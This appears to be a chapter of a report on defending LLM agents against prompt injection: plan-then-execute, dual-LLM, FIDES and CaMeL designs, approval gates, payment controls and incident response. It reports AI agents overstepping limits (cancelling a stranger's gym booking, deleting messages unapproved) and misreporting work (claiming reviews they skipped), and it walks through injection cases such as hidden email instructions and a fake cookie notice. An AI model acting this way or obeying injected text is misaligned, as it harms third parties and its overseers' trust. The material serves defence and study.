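If a thief's email gets past the example company's detector and the model obeys it, the software around the model can still block the harmful tool calls. In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) propose that once an agent has taken in untrusted input, this software must make it impossible for that input to trigger a harmful action. They doubt that a general-purpose agent can meet this standard with current models, but an agent with a narrow job can if its designers accept limits on what it can do.

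### Deciding the steps before reading

An ordinary agent chooses each step after reading the result of the last one, so anything it reads can change what it does next. A plan-then-execute agent chooses its steps first:

1. An employee asks the agent to send tomorrow's delivery schedule to the dock manager.
2. The model, which has seen only this request, writes a plan: read tomorrow's bookings, then email them to the dock manager.
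3. The orchestration layer runs those two steps and blocks any other call.

A haulier might hide an instruction in a booking note telling the agent to send the company's price list to a stranger. The agent can't carry it out, because no step in its plan opens the price list and the plan already names the recipient. But the haulier can still alter the text of the email, for example to tell the dock manager that tomorrow's steel delivery is cancelled.

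The protection is weaker when the plan includes a search and a reply to an outsider. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe an assistant that answers an email using information from the user's inbox. Without changing the assistant's plan, a hidden instruction in that email could make the assistant search for more sensitive information and encode it in the reply with invisible characters.

### A model that reads but cannot act

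The dual LLM pattern, which Willison proposed in 2023, divides the work between two models. A privileged model plans and calls tools but never sees untrusted text. A quarantined model reads untrusted text but has no tools. Conventional software passes values between them:

1. The privileged model asks for the new delivery date in a supplier's email.
2. The software gives the email to the quarantined model and stores the answer in a variable called DATE.
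3. The privileged model, which sees only the variable's name, calls the booking tool with DATE as an argument.
4. The software inserts the stored value when it runs the call.

If the email causes the quarantined model to answer with an order to pay someone, that order is stored in DATE. The booking tool rejects it because it isn't a date, and the privileged model never reads it. By contrast, the central agent in Google's Gemini assistants read the planted event titles.

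A company can also use a fresh quarantined model for each document. To compare three quotations, it would have each copy read one and return a price and a delivery time, then rank the results with ordinary software. A seller that hides an instruction to reject competing quotations can then affect only its own entry. It can still lie about its delivery time, but that risk existed before agents.

Injected instructions can still manipulate the quarantined model when it is kept apart from the privileged one. If the quarantined model drafts a reply from a supplier's email and the company's contracts, an injection in the email can make it include contract prices, and the privileged model will send the draft without seeing it. To prevent this, the software has to record that the draft contains contract data.

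### Labels that follow the data

Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, describe FIDES, a Microsoft research system that attaches labels to the data an agent handles. An integrity label records who could have written a value, and a confidentiality label records who may read it. When the agent combines two values *x* and *y*, the result *xy* gets:

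writers(*xy*) = writers(*x*) ∪ writers(*y*)

readers(*xy*) = readers(*x*) ∩ readers(*y*)

At the example company, purchasing and finance may read the contract prices, while purchasing, the dock staff and the steel supplier may read the supplier's delivery booking. Only purchasing may read a message that draws on both. If an injection gets contract prices into the supplier's confirmation, the software can block the message without recognising the injection, because the supplier isn't on the message's list of permitted readers.

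FIDES checks two kinds of policy before a tool call. One allows a consequential action only if untrusted data did not influence it. The other allows the agent to send information only if every recipient is permitted to read it.

These rules would soon paralyse an ordinary agent. Once it has read a stranger's email, its whole context counts as untrusted and it can take no consequential action. FIDES avoids this by hiding data from the model:

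1. A tool returns its results with labels.
2. If a value is less trusted than the context, FIDES stores it in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name.
3. The model can pass the variable to another tool, or have a quarantined model extract something from it.
4. If the model has to see the value to choose its next step, it can open the variable, but the context then takes on the value's label.
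5. Before each tool call, FIDES checks the labels of the call and its arguments against the policy.

The policy can also depend on how much information a value can hold. A yes-or-no answer can't contain an instruction, so a company might let the agent act on one even if it came from a stranger's email. For example, a quarantined model first answers whether an email contains a meeting request. If it does, the model extracts the details into a variable, which goes to the calendar tool without the planning model reading it. An attacker could create an unwanted meeting this way but couldn't make the agent do anything else.

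Costa and colleagues tested FIDES with GPT-4o on AgentDojo's simulated tasks. The table shows the share of tasks each agent completed without attacks and, from a separate test, the number of attacks that succeeded. The attack counts leave out cases that the researchers thought AgentDojo had misjudged or that did no real harm.

| Agent | Office | Travel | Banking | Messaging | Successful attacks |
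|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, no policies | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% | 152 |
| Ordinary, with policies | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% | 0 |
| FIDES, no policies | 63.5% | 50.0% | 65.0% | 63.8% | 21 |
| FIDES, with policies | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% | 0 |

The policies stopped every attack with either agent, so the main benefit of FIDES is completing more tasks under them. Averaged over the four settings, it completed about 50% of tasks under the policies, compared with 42% for the ordinary agent. But the ordinary agent completed 84% without policies, so a company that adopted them would give up a lot of completed work. With o1, a stronger OpenAI model, FIDES's advantage grew from 8 percentage points to 16, and today's models may do better still.

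The zeros need careful interpretation because the researchers marked a field as untrusted if at least one AgentDojo attack targeted it, while a real company has to label its data without knowing where an attack will come from. The zeros also exclude attacks that changed only the wording of a text, although a false summary can be enough to mislead a purchasing team.

### How CaMeL works

CaMeL, short for "Capabilities for Machine Learning", is a Google DeepMind design that Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025. It combines a fixed plan, a quarantined model and labels. FIDES chooses one step at a time, whereas CaMeL writes a program for the whole task before it reads any outside data. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe how it works:

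1. The privileged model receives the user's request, which CaMeL trusts, and writes a program in a restricted form of the language Python.
2. An interpreter, which is conventional software, runs the program. Only the interpreter can call tools.
3. When the program needs something from untrusted text, the interpreter calls the quarantined model, which returns it in a set form, such as an email address.
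4. The interpreter attaches a record, called a capability, to every value. It lists the value's sources and who may read it.
5. Before each tool call, a policy examines the tool, the arguments and their capabilities. It then allows or denies the call and gives a reason. Each policy is itself a short Python function.

An injected instruction therefore can't add a step to the program. It can change the values the program handles, and the policies determine where those values may go. In a program that looks up Bob's address in a chat channel and sends him a message, an attacker can post a false address but can't add a bank transfer. The policy for sending messages determines whether the message goes to the false address.

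This protection is only as good as the interpreter and the policies. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) points out that CaMeL has no mathematical proof of security covering every program it might write, and that CaMeL's developers call such formal work a crucial next step.

### One email with two requests

The fastener supplier emails the example company to move a delivery from Thursday to Friday at ten. The same message gives a new bank account for future invoices.

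CaMeL plans from a trusted request, but here no employee has made one, because the email itself set off the agent. The company has to write the request in advance, for example: "When a supplier asks to move a delivery, move it if the slot is free, and pass anything else to staff." The privileged model can turn that into a program without seeing the email:

```
email  = read_email(new_message)

fields = quarantined_model(email,
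             order_number, date, time,
             other_request: yes or no)

order = find_open_order(fields.order_number)
slot  = find_free_slot(fields.date, fields.time)

if order and slot exist:
    move_delivery(order, slot)
else:
    pass_to_staff(email)

if fields.other_request is yes:
    pass_to_staff(email)
```

The company also writes a policy for each tool that changes something:

```
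policy for move_delivery(order, slot):
    allow if the email came from the order's supplier
         and slot is within 2 days of the date first agreed
    otherwise deny

policy for change_bank_account(supplier, account):
    allow if the only source of account is
             the finance team's own entry form
    otherwise deny
```

The policy lets the date and time from the email reach the booking tool. The email also contains a new account number, but the program has no step that changes a bank account, and the quarantined model has no field for returning one. If an injection makes the model put the account number in the order field, the search finds no matching order and the email goes to staff.

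Suppose a developer later adds a step that copies suppliers' new bank details into their records. The interpreter has recorded that the account number came from an email, so the policy denies the call. The policy would also block a genuine change of bank, so staff would have to enter it themselves.

The delivery moves to Friday whether or not the supplier wanted the change. A thief with access to the supplier's mailbox could therefore delay it by up to two days. The company accepts this risk because a two-day delay is much easier to recover from than a stolen payment. The two-day limit has to be measured from the originally agreed date, or the thief could keep moving the delivery two days at a time.

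The check on the sender needs reliable information too. Costa and colleagues note that mail servers can authenticate a sender's address with DMARC, a standard for detecting forged addresses. The company could then trust the address but not the body of the email.

### How much work CaMeL gets done

Published accounts differ widely on how much CaMeL reduces task performance. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that it stops nearly all attacks in AgentDojo with comparable task performance. Tallam and Miller (2025), in *Operationalizing CaMeL*, put its completion rate at 67%, but this figure is second-hand and comes from a company proposing its own improvements.

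Garby and colleagues reran CaMeL on AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks, three times each with two models. With its policies on, CaMeL completed 18 of 48 runs (37.5%) with each model, and roughly twice as many with the policies off. The policies blocked every attack in the attacked runs that finished, but some did not finish. CaMeL also completed few of the rewritten office tasks given to GPT-5.6 Luna.

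These figures come from different tasks and models, and the choice of policies affects them at least as much. Strict policies make some tasks impossible. For example, if a bank customer asks the agent to pay the bill in a file, the agent can't do it, because the policy forbids untrusted data, such as the file's contents, from determining a payment.

Garby and colleagues also worked out which part of the design stopped the attacks. In 97 of the 144 pairings of a banking task with an attack, the attack needed a tool call or file that would never appear in the program for the user's task, so planning first is generally enough to stop it. For instance, if the user asks for a summary of recent transactions, the program has no step for sending money.

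The other 47 pairings were harder because the program already contained the steps the attacker needed. In these pairings, CaMeL without policies resisted 138 of 141 attacks with one model, MiMo-v2.5. Adding policies stopped the last three attacks but halved the number of completed tasks. The policies may be more useful outside the benchmark, which used standard attacks, because a thief who has studied the company's routine would concentrate on the steps it already contains. At the example company, those steps include payments, so it makes sense to keep strict policies for payments and use looser ones for delivery slots.

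Two of the supposedly easy cases also produced surprises. When the user asked CaMeL to follow the instructions in a file, it wrote a program that could run whichever tool the file named, which let attackers choose the action when the policies were off. Planning first helps only if the plan doesn't let untrusted text determine the action.

*AutoDojo* tested CaMeL and a related system, DRIFT, against AgentDojo's fixed attacks and against newly generated ones. In most of these tests, fewer than 3% of attacks succeeded. Against an undefended agent running on Gemini 2.5 Flash, 50.4% of the fixed attacks and 34.7% of the generated ones succeeded.

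CaMeL is also slow. *ToolFence* (2026), which proposes a rival defence, found CaMeL significantly slower than filters and prompt-based defences, partly because it has to write a longer program where other agents pick a tool. Tallam and Miller estimate that having the quarantined model read ten emails could take more than ten seconds. That delay would annoy someone waiting for a chatbot to reply, but it hardly matters for an agent that processes supplier mail in the background.

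### Successors and flaws

Labels protect data only where the software tracks them correctly. Garby and colleagues found ways for private information to leak from CaMeL. When a secret determines which of two paths a program takes, CaMeL labels the changes made on that path but doesn't account for what an observer could learn from the steps the program skipped. A blocked call can also reveal one bit of a secret, and an attacker could repeat the process to learn more because the tracking doesn't cover the software that retries failed programs. FIDES doesn't track secrets through a program's choices. Its developers deliberately left this out because blocking such leaks would rule out too many ordinary tasks.

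To close these gaps, Garby and colleagues designed a small programming language with machine-checked proofs about how labels spread, and used it to build an agent called Randori. On the banking tasks, Randori completed roughly twice as many tasks as CaMeL with policies and resisted all but 2 of 1,296 attacks.

Randori completes more tasks because its plans can "endorse" an untrusted value, explicitly treating it as trusted for a stated purpose. The agent writes these endorsements before it reads any outside data, and a reviewer can find them in the program. But both successful attacks relied on an endorsement. The user had asked the agent to read a file and follow its payment instructions, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents with a false payment request. CaMeL's developers had encountered the same case and excluded it from the attacks their system is meant to stop.

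This is the most worrying result for a purchasing team, because much of its job is paying bills based on documents. Without the endorsement, the agent blocked the attack but also couldn't pay genuine bills from files. The example company can avoid choosing between blocking the attack and paying genuine bills by taking the account from the supplier master record and the amount from the purchase order, instead of using the invoice for either.

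Another system, TypeGuard, checks the agent's programs with the type system of the programming language Haskell. Garby and colleagues report that it resisted all 105 attacks in AgentDojo's messaging setting, but turning the policies on reduced the tasks it completed from 15 of 21 to 8. CaMeL completed 7 under the same conditions, so it isn't the only system that loses useful work.

CaMeL's policies look at one tool call at a time and only when the call is about to run. CaMeLoT, the extension by Nikolaou and colleagues, checks the whole program beforehand. It turns the program into a map of every path the program could take, then tests that map against rules such as this one:

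Always(send money ⇒ neither recipient nor amount comes from an untrusted source)

If a path breaks a rule, CaMeLoT reports the problem to the privileged model, which revises the program. A rule can also require a later action. The example company could require that every moved delivery be followed by a notice to the dock staff. The check avoids starting tasks that would fail at the last step, but it is deliberately conservative about loops and may reject some safe programs.

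Some ordering systems have no connector, so an agent must use them through the screen. This is harder to plan in advance because the effect of a click depends on what is under the pointer. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the privileged model write a program with branches for everything the screen might show. The programs averaged about 41 tool calls, compared with 5 for CaMeL on AgentDojo. The system kept up to 57% of leading models' performance on a computer-use test.

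An attacker couldn't add steps to these programs but could influence which branch ran. In one of the researchers' attacks, an advertisement imitated a cookie notice. The program had a branch for closing cookie notices, so the agent clicked on the advertisement and went to the attacker's site. Foerster and colleagues left out data policies because a click alone contains little data for a policy to check. They expect any defence against this trick to be probabilistic, so a company that wants firm guarantees should prefer connectors with clearly defined functions.

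### The Agents Rule of Two

Most companies won't build an interpreter of their own. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) offers a simpler test for developers, based partly on Willison's lethal trifecta. Within one session, an agent should have no more than two of these properties:

- A: it processes untrusted input.
- B: it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it changes something or communicates with the outside.

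An agent that needs all three properties in one session shouldn't act without a person's approval or some other reliable check. Property C covers any change the agent makes, so the rule, unlike the trifecta, also applies when an injected instruction gets the agent to enter a false bank account.

A scheduling agent that reads invitations (A), sees everyone's calendar (B) and moves meetings (C) has all three properties. The company could remove B by showing the agent only free and busy times, or C by having it propose changes for an employee to confirm. It could also remove A by having the agent accept requests only from trusted senders, though an attacker who had taken over a supplier's email account could still get instructions through.

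The answer is less clear for an agent that reads suppliers' mail and books dock slots, and sensible people could disagree about it. The dock schedule contains little private information, which suggests that the agent has only A and C. However, a wrong booking can stop the production line, which arguably makes the schedule a sensitive system. If so, the rule calls for approval or another reliable check on each booking, and the policy on delivery changes could serve as that check.

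A purchasing agent has to read quotations and invoices, use confidential prices and supplier records, and place orders or queue payments. It can't do the whole job without all three abilities. The company could use one session to read quotations and another to place orders, but if the reading session passes on free text, the ordering session is still processing untrusted input. Passing only a price, a quantity and a date largely solves this, and is much the same as using a quarantined model.

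The rule also treats an agent that can book a slot the same as one that can pay any account, because both have property C. Meta presents the rule as a supplement to least privilege, and the example company would still need the narrower permissions it gave its agent. Meta also acknowledges that some background processes are hard to fit into the rule because nobody is around to approve each action. The example company's agent usually works this way.

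### False data, faulty policies and open-ended tasks

These designs can't verify that a permitted value is true. A haulier can report a delivery time it doesn't intend to keep, or a supplier can quote a price it will later raise, and the software will process either value as designed. Labels help an investigator trace the false value to its source, but only after the delivery is late or the price has risen.

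A policy can also be wrong. If the example company allowed a change of bank account whenever the request came from the supplier's address on file, a thief with access to the supplier's mailbox could redirect the payments even though every label was accurate. Tallam and Miller warn that a large organisation with hundreds of tools could end up with inconsistent and duplicated policies that nobody reviews as a whole. The example company has far fewer tools and could start with policies for those that move money or send information outside the company.

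Even a sound policy may allow a badly reasoned action. In one FIDES test, the user asked the agent to change a password if it found a suspicious transaction. GPT-4o saw a large amount, decided it was suspicious and changed the password without reading the transaction's description. The policy allowed this because the amount counted as trusted. If the model had read the untrusted description first, as a careful person would, FIDES should have blocked the change.

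CaMeL and FIDES also assume that the user's own request is safe. An employee who copies a paragraph from a supplier's email into a request to the agent may copy an injection with it, and the privileged model will then base its plan on the attacker's text. The company could have employees refer the agent to the email instead of pasting from it, so that the email's text keeps the untrusted label.

Open-ended work is the hardest to protect, because the agent doesn't know what to do until it has read the message. Costa and colleagues sorted AgentDojo's tasks by whether the steps depended on the data the agent read. The steps depended on that data in only 5% of office tasks, but in 43.8% of banking tasks and 42.9% of messaging tasks. This suggests these designs suit an assistant that answers employees' requests better than one that works through a supplier inbox by itself.

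The company can narrow the gap by giving the quarantined model a short list of routines, such as moving a delivery or confirming an order. The model would pick one for each email, and emails that didn't fit any routine would go to a person. Costa and colleagues describe this approach but left it out of the version they tested on AgentDojo, so their results don't show how well it works. An attacker could still make the model pick the wrong routine, so each one has to be safe to run at the wrong time.

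### From prototypes to products

The test results for FIDES, CaMeL and Randori come from research systems in simulated settings, and Meta calls the agents in its article hypothetical. This evidence doesn't show how well the designs work in commercial products, or how much of a real purchasing team's mail they could handle. Microsoft has published code and a tutorial for FIDES, so developers can try it on their own tasks.

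A buyer can still use these designs by asking a vendor whether the model that chooses actions is kept from reading the text of incoming mail, and whether conventional software can trace a bank account number to its source before a payment goes out. If the vendor says yes, the buyer should ask to see the agent handle a week of ordinary supplier mail with those checks switched on, because someone will be tempted to switch them off if the agent finishes only a third of the work.

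## Approvals, payment checks, monitoring and recovery

The example company's agent can't do its job without some permissions that can lead to harm. The company therefore has to decide which actions the agent may take alone, and how staff will notice and repair the ones that go wrong. These decisions matter even without an attacker, as an Australian case reported in August 2026 illustrates.

### The assistant that removed a stranger from a waiting list

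A man whom the broadcaster ABC called Andrew asked his AI assistant to book gym classes. The assistant was OpenClaw, the open-source agent from Okta's test, running on Anthropic's Claude. According to The Next Web's *An AI agent deleted a stranger from a gym waitlist*, the agent found that it could book classes months further ahead than the gym allowed. Andrew was fourth on the waiting list for one class and asked whether the agent could move him to the top. It replied that it had cancelled the first person's place while testing the booking system, which had moved him up to third.

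Andrew told the agent to undo the change, but it couldn't. The booking system checked whose account was involved when someone made a reservation or joined a waiting list, but not when someone cancelled. The agent could therefore cancel a stranger's place but not restore it, and the stranger would have to rejoin at the end of the list.

Accounts differ on whether Andrew's question prompted the cancellation. The Next Web reports that the agent had already cancelled the place before he asked, while Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) puts the cancellation after his request. Schneier's *AI Genie in the Wild* (2026) quotes a passage from the ABC that fits either order. The order affects how much blame Andrew deserves. Security researcher Florian Roth argued that Andrew had asked for something no legitimate feature could provide. The published details seem to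 come mostly from Andrew and his messages, and the booking-software company told the ABC that it doesn't discuss specific security matters.

In a notice about the case, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) stressed that Andrew had not explicitly approved the removal and that the agent could not reverse it. A filter for injected instructions would have found nothing, because nobody had injected any. An approval gate, which is ordinary software that holds a certain kind of tool call until a person approves it, would have worked whatever the agent's reason for cancelling.

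Telling the agent to ask first gives weaker protection. Yan (2026) recounts in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* that a safety researcher told an agent to confirm before acting, but it began deleting messages from her inbox anyway. Andrew's agent waited for his approval before emailing the software company about the flaw, but had earlier cancelled a stranger's place without waiting for it. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend that a system's designers or operators, never the agent, decide which actions need approval.

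The example company could also be in the gym's position. If hauliers' agents can book its dock, its booking system has to check who owns a slot before cancelling it.

### Sorting actions by harm and reversibility

The agencies advise classifying an agent's actions by potential impact, likelihood and reversibility. The table does this for the example company.

| Action | Worst likely result | Can the company undo it? | Treatment |
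|---|---|---|---|
| Look up stock; draft a reply or an order | A misleading draft | Yes | Automatic |
| Move a delivery by up to two days and confirm it | A late delivery | Usually | Automatic, with a notice to dock staff |
| Issue a routine order to an existing supplier | Surplus stock | Until the supplier ships | Four-hour delay |
| Change a delivery contact | Messages to the wrong person | Yes, once someone notices | One-day delay, with a notice to the old contact |
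| Cancel an order or a delivery | An idle production line | Often not | One approver |
| Send prices or contracts outside the company | A leak | No | One approver |
| Pay a matched invoice to the account on file | Money in a thief's account | Rarely | One approver |
| Change a supplier's bank account; pay above the daily cap | A series of stolen payments | Rarely | Two approvers, and only staff can start it |

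With a delay, the action runs after a fixed time unless someone on the team cancels it. This takes less effort than approval, but it protects the company only if someone checks the pending action in time. A delay suits routine orders because the company can still cancel them for a while and a surplus is a tolerable mistake. It doesn't suit payments, because an unnoticed payment may be impossible to recover.

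The software should assign each action's tier by what the action does, not by the tool's name. An agent could move a delivery by cancelling the old slot and then booking a new one. This counts as a cancellation, because another haulier might take the old slot in between. The software also has to add up small actions, or an attacker could avoid a stricter tier by placing twenty routine orders instead of one large one.

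### What the approver needs to see

An agent's own account of an action is poor evidence for approving it. Lee and colleagues found that an agent's final message can leave out an injected action. Even without an attack, agents overstate how much they have checked. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a finding that coding agents skipped files they were supposed to review in 68% of runs, and in 80% of those runs they claimed a complete review or didn't disclose the gap. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) warns that the system that took an action may also write the explanation and confidence statement used to justify it.

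Approvers may also need more than an accurate description of the next step. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the auditor only summary totals. A hidden instruction in a vendor's note leads the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file. The agent then asks permission to send the file to the auditor. The auditor is an approved recipient and the file has an ordinary name, so the request looks fine unless the approver knows where the contents came from.

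In a test of four approval screens, 80 volunteers made 960 decisions about email, calendars, documents and procurement. Half of the requests broke a restriction the user had set.

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the tool call as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
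| The user's restriction and a log of every step as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, organised around the action's consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from showing people more facts. The last screen added a single statement of what the action would do, linked to the logged steps that supported it. Its advantage over the plain log could be due to chance, since only 20 people used each screen. Even with the best screen, people approved about a quarter of the unsafe requests.

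For the $6,000 payment to the kit supplier, conventional software should fetch these facts directly from the systems that hold them:

- the supplier's name and bank account, the date the account last changed, and who confirmed the change by phone
- the quantities and prices on the order, the dock staff's count and the invoice
- the email, employee request or standing rule that started the task
- the exact payment that will run if the approver agrees

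The bank account's change history matters most because, after a successful fraud, the master record contains the thief's account. An approver who sees that the account changed nine days ago, with no recorded call to confirm the change, has a reason to stop. If the amount or the account changes after approval, the software should cancel the approval and request a new one.

### How often people catch a bad action

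People who have to approve many requests tend to stop reading them, which security engineers call approval fatigue. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of those prompts are probably harmless, so this figure alone doesn't show carelessness. Anthropic therefore paid 1,053 testers to do coding work and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers blocked 13.6% of these commands. The block rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

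An automated check blocked 89.0% of the same commands. People caught only six that the check missed, so using both would have raised the share blocked to 89.6%. Anthropic sells this check and published the study to explain why it was replacing manual approval. The testers also worked in someone else's test environment, where a mistake would have had no consequences for them. A finance employee who releases the company's own money might be more careful, but it would be unwise to assume so.

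In Yan's study, which is closer to office work, 113 people without a software background supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which nobody had asked for. Participants who had to approve every action allowed 40% of the unrequested ones. One of these was a call to the airport to confirm a flight, which many people would welcome, and 88% approved it. Participants allowed about 32% of the other six, which included reading private messages and deleting an old timesheet.

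Another group set standing rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action. This group blocked even less, because it chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules and then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions it was asked about. Yan added some late recruits only to this group, so the comparison was not fully randomized. Still, an "ask" rule only postpones the decision. The example company's rule that the agent may never change a bank account doesn't have this weakness.

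People do even worse when nothing prompts them to look for a problem. In *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026), 303 participants worked with a compromised agent on tasks such as choosing a job candidate, and only 8.6% noticed the deception. Technical experts were sometimes easier to deceive. Warnings worked best when they interrupted the task and were quick to verify. A better display can also make users overconfident. In the user studies in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), a redesigned view of the agent's steps increased users' confidence, especially when they were wrong.

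*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 real-world reports of agents mishandling files and found that user review played a part in 105, including 80 in which the user had switched on automatic approval. Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar prompts and skipping reviews under time pressure.

A company should therefore use software to block what it can and keep approvals for the few actions where a person has information the software lacks. Hossain and colleagues also tested their monitoring software as a gate that blocked actions without human review. Across 120 malicious runs, the gate cut the number in which one agent did something unauthorised from 52 to 6, while the number of legitimate tasks completed fell from 104 to 100. The agents used small open models, and the monitor had complete records, which a company with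 a dozen connectors may not have.

### Payment controls that don't depend on the agent

Finance departments already have controls to prevent losses when a fraudster deceives a clerk, and the same controls work when the fraudster deceives an agent. The most important safeguard against the bank-detail fraud is an out-of-band check, which confirms a request through a channel the requester doesn't control. Before anyone changes a supplier's bank details, an employee calls the supplier on a number that was on file before the request arrived.

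A thief could send a new phone number one week and new bank details the next, so a supplier's phone number needs the same protection as its bank details. Calling the supplier is also safer than accepting an incoming call, since anyone can claim to be the supplier's bookkeeper. The employee should ask the supplier to read out the new account number. If a thief has intercepted a genuine notice and altered only the number, a supplier asked "Have you changed banks?" will truthfully say yes.

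A second control separates editing supplier records from releasing payments, so that no employee, agent or access token can do both. One deceived or dishonest person then can't complete the theft alone. This fails if the second approver simply trusts the first, so the second should check the record of the call rather than rely on the first approver's sign-off.

The company can also wait, say, five working days before it first pays a new account, and tell the supplier's old contacts about the change straight away. This gives a real supplier who knows nothing about the new account time to object. Occasionally, a supplier who really has changed banks will be paid late.

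### What a spending cap guarantees

Spending caps limit the damage when every other control fails. If *C* is the most that can leave the company in a day and *T* is the number of days between reconciliations, the loss *L* before detection satisfies:

*L* ≤ *C* × *T*

A cap of $20,000 a day and a reconciliation every three days limit the company's loss to $60,000, but only if several conditions hold.

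A payment cap has to apply to the total an attacker could trigger across all suppliers, accounts and agents. A limit of $20,000 per payment would still let an attacker make any number of payments. The bank or payment system has to enforce the cap, and the agent's credentials must not allow anyone to raise it.

The time at which the daily cap resets also affects how much a thief could take. Suppose the company reconciles at noon on Monday and again at noon on Thursday, but the cap resets at midnight. A thief could take $20,000 on Monday afternoon, on Tuesday, on Wednesday and on Thursday morning, or $80,000 in three days. Applying the cap to any 24-hour period avoids this. If the reconciliation takes a day to finish and payments continue meanwhile, the thief could take another day's worth of payments.

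The hardest condition to meet is that the reconciliation must detect the theft. Comparing the bank statement with the supplier master record would not reveal it, because both show the thief's account. Staff have to compare payments with something the thief couldn't alter, such as the log of confirmed bank changes or the suppliers' statements of what they have received. If the company waits three weeks for a supplier to complain, the maximum loss rises to 21 × $20,000, or $420,000. The actual loss may be much smaller if, as in the kit supplier's case, the thief diverts only one supplier's invoices.

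The figure also covers only money paid out. It leaves out surplus stock, idle machines and stolen data, none of which a payment cap can limit.

### Logs and warning signs

When something goes wrong, investigators need to connect what the agent read to what it did. For each tool call, a useful log contains:

- the content the agent had read by then, or a reference to a stored copy
- where the content came from, including the sender and whether the mail system authenticated the address
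- the call itself, with its exact details and the result
- the authority behind it, meaning the agent's identity, the token and its scopes, and the request or rule that started the task
- any approval, with what the approver saw

If logs link an agent's answers to the memory notes it used, and those notes to their sources, an investigator can start from a wrong bank account, find the note that marked it as legitimate and trace that note to a stranger's email. With only a list of tool calls, the investigator would see an employee asking a question and the agent answering it.

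The agent must not be able to alter its own log. The agencies advise giving agents no write access to logs and having a person review any deletion request before it goes through. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, the co-founder of a security vendor recommends relying on logs from the receiving systems, such as the mail provider or ordering system, and treating the agent's own account as unverified. This also works when the agent runs on a vendor's servers and the customer may never see its internal records.

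Companies also need to keep logs long enough to investigate incidents that are discovered late. TechRadar mentions a false tip that one of Anthropic's models sent to Philadelphia police, which went undetected for 72 days. A company that deletes logs after 30 days would have had no record of the incident left to examine. But logs that contain the text of every email are themselves worth stealing, so companies should restrict who can read them.

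Some warning signs are specific enough to trigger an automatic pause:

- a change of bank account followed within days by a payment to it
- a message to a new recipient soon after the agent has opened contracts or price lists
- a tool call that nothing in the original request explains
- several resubmissions of a rejected invoice with different wording
- a final message that omits an action in the log
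- a run of approvals within a few seconds of each other

A sudden rise in the amount of text the model processes can be another sign. ExecutiveGov's *CISA, Allies Issue AI Token Consumption Guidance* reports that cyber agencies from five countries suggest monitoring for such spikes, which may indicate exfiltration. A large but legitimate task can cause the same spike, so it is better suited to triggering an alert than to pausing the agent.

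### Stopping the agent and repairing the damage

An alert is of little use if nobody has the authority to act on it. Roth, quoted in Help Net Security's *ARTEX, Cairn and friends* (2026), points out that an alert can arrive in seconds while the decision to take a production system offline takes an hour. The American cyber agency CISA has urged organisations to name the staff who may contain an attack, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Warns of Agentic AI-Fueled Cyberattacks Against Federal Agencies*. Both were discussing attackers who use agents, but their points apply equally well to a hijacked purchasing agent. The example company should let anyone on the team stop the agent without asking, because a false alarm means only a few hours of manual work.

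After a suspected attack, the company would then work in this order:

1. Stop the agent. This includes its triggers and every delayed action still waiting to run. If money has already gone out, a second employee calls the bank at the same time, because the chance of recovering it falls quickly.
2. Revoke the tokens, including refresh tokens, with each provider. As Composio's customers learned, deleting a connection in one product may leave the provider's token working.
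3. Save a copy of the agent's memory and logs for the investigation, then clear the memory or restore a version from before the attack. An agent that restarts with the false note still in place may repeat the harm.
4. Reverse what it did, starting with whatever will soon become irreversible. Orders that ship this afternoon come before surplus bookings for next month. Staff also need to check changes that people made on the agent's advice.
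5. Notify suppliers, by phone where their bank details or the company's own mailbox may be involved. They need to know which messages to ignore and whether their prices or contracts leaked.

The agent should return with read access only and regain its other permissions one at a time. The company should practise these steps beforehand, partly to find out who knows how to revoke the tokens.

Official guidance on such incidents only partly covers a company like this. In October 2026, NIST, the National Security Agency and CISA published practices for incidents in training and evaluating highly capable AI. According to TechRadar, the practices are mainly for organisations that do this work, although they may also apply to companies that deploy such agents. Their definition of a control incident excludes actions caused by an outsider's prompt injection, which a purchasing team has most reason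 to plan for.

### Whether agents should handle purchasing at all

The six security agencies advise using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks because agents can behave unexpectedly, faults can spread through connected systems, and standards, security tools and test methods are still immature. Until these improve, they want organisations to prioritise reversibility and containment over efficiency. They also suggest asking whether a repetitive task needs an agent, since a simpler process may carry less risk. The Canadian edition of their guidance, the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Careful adoption of agentic AI* (2026), was still on the agency's site in September.

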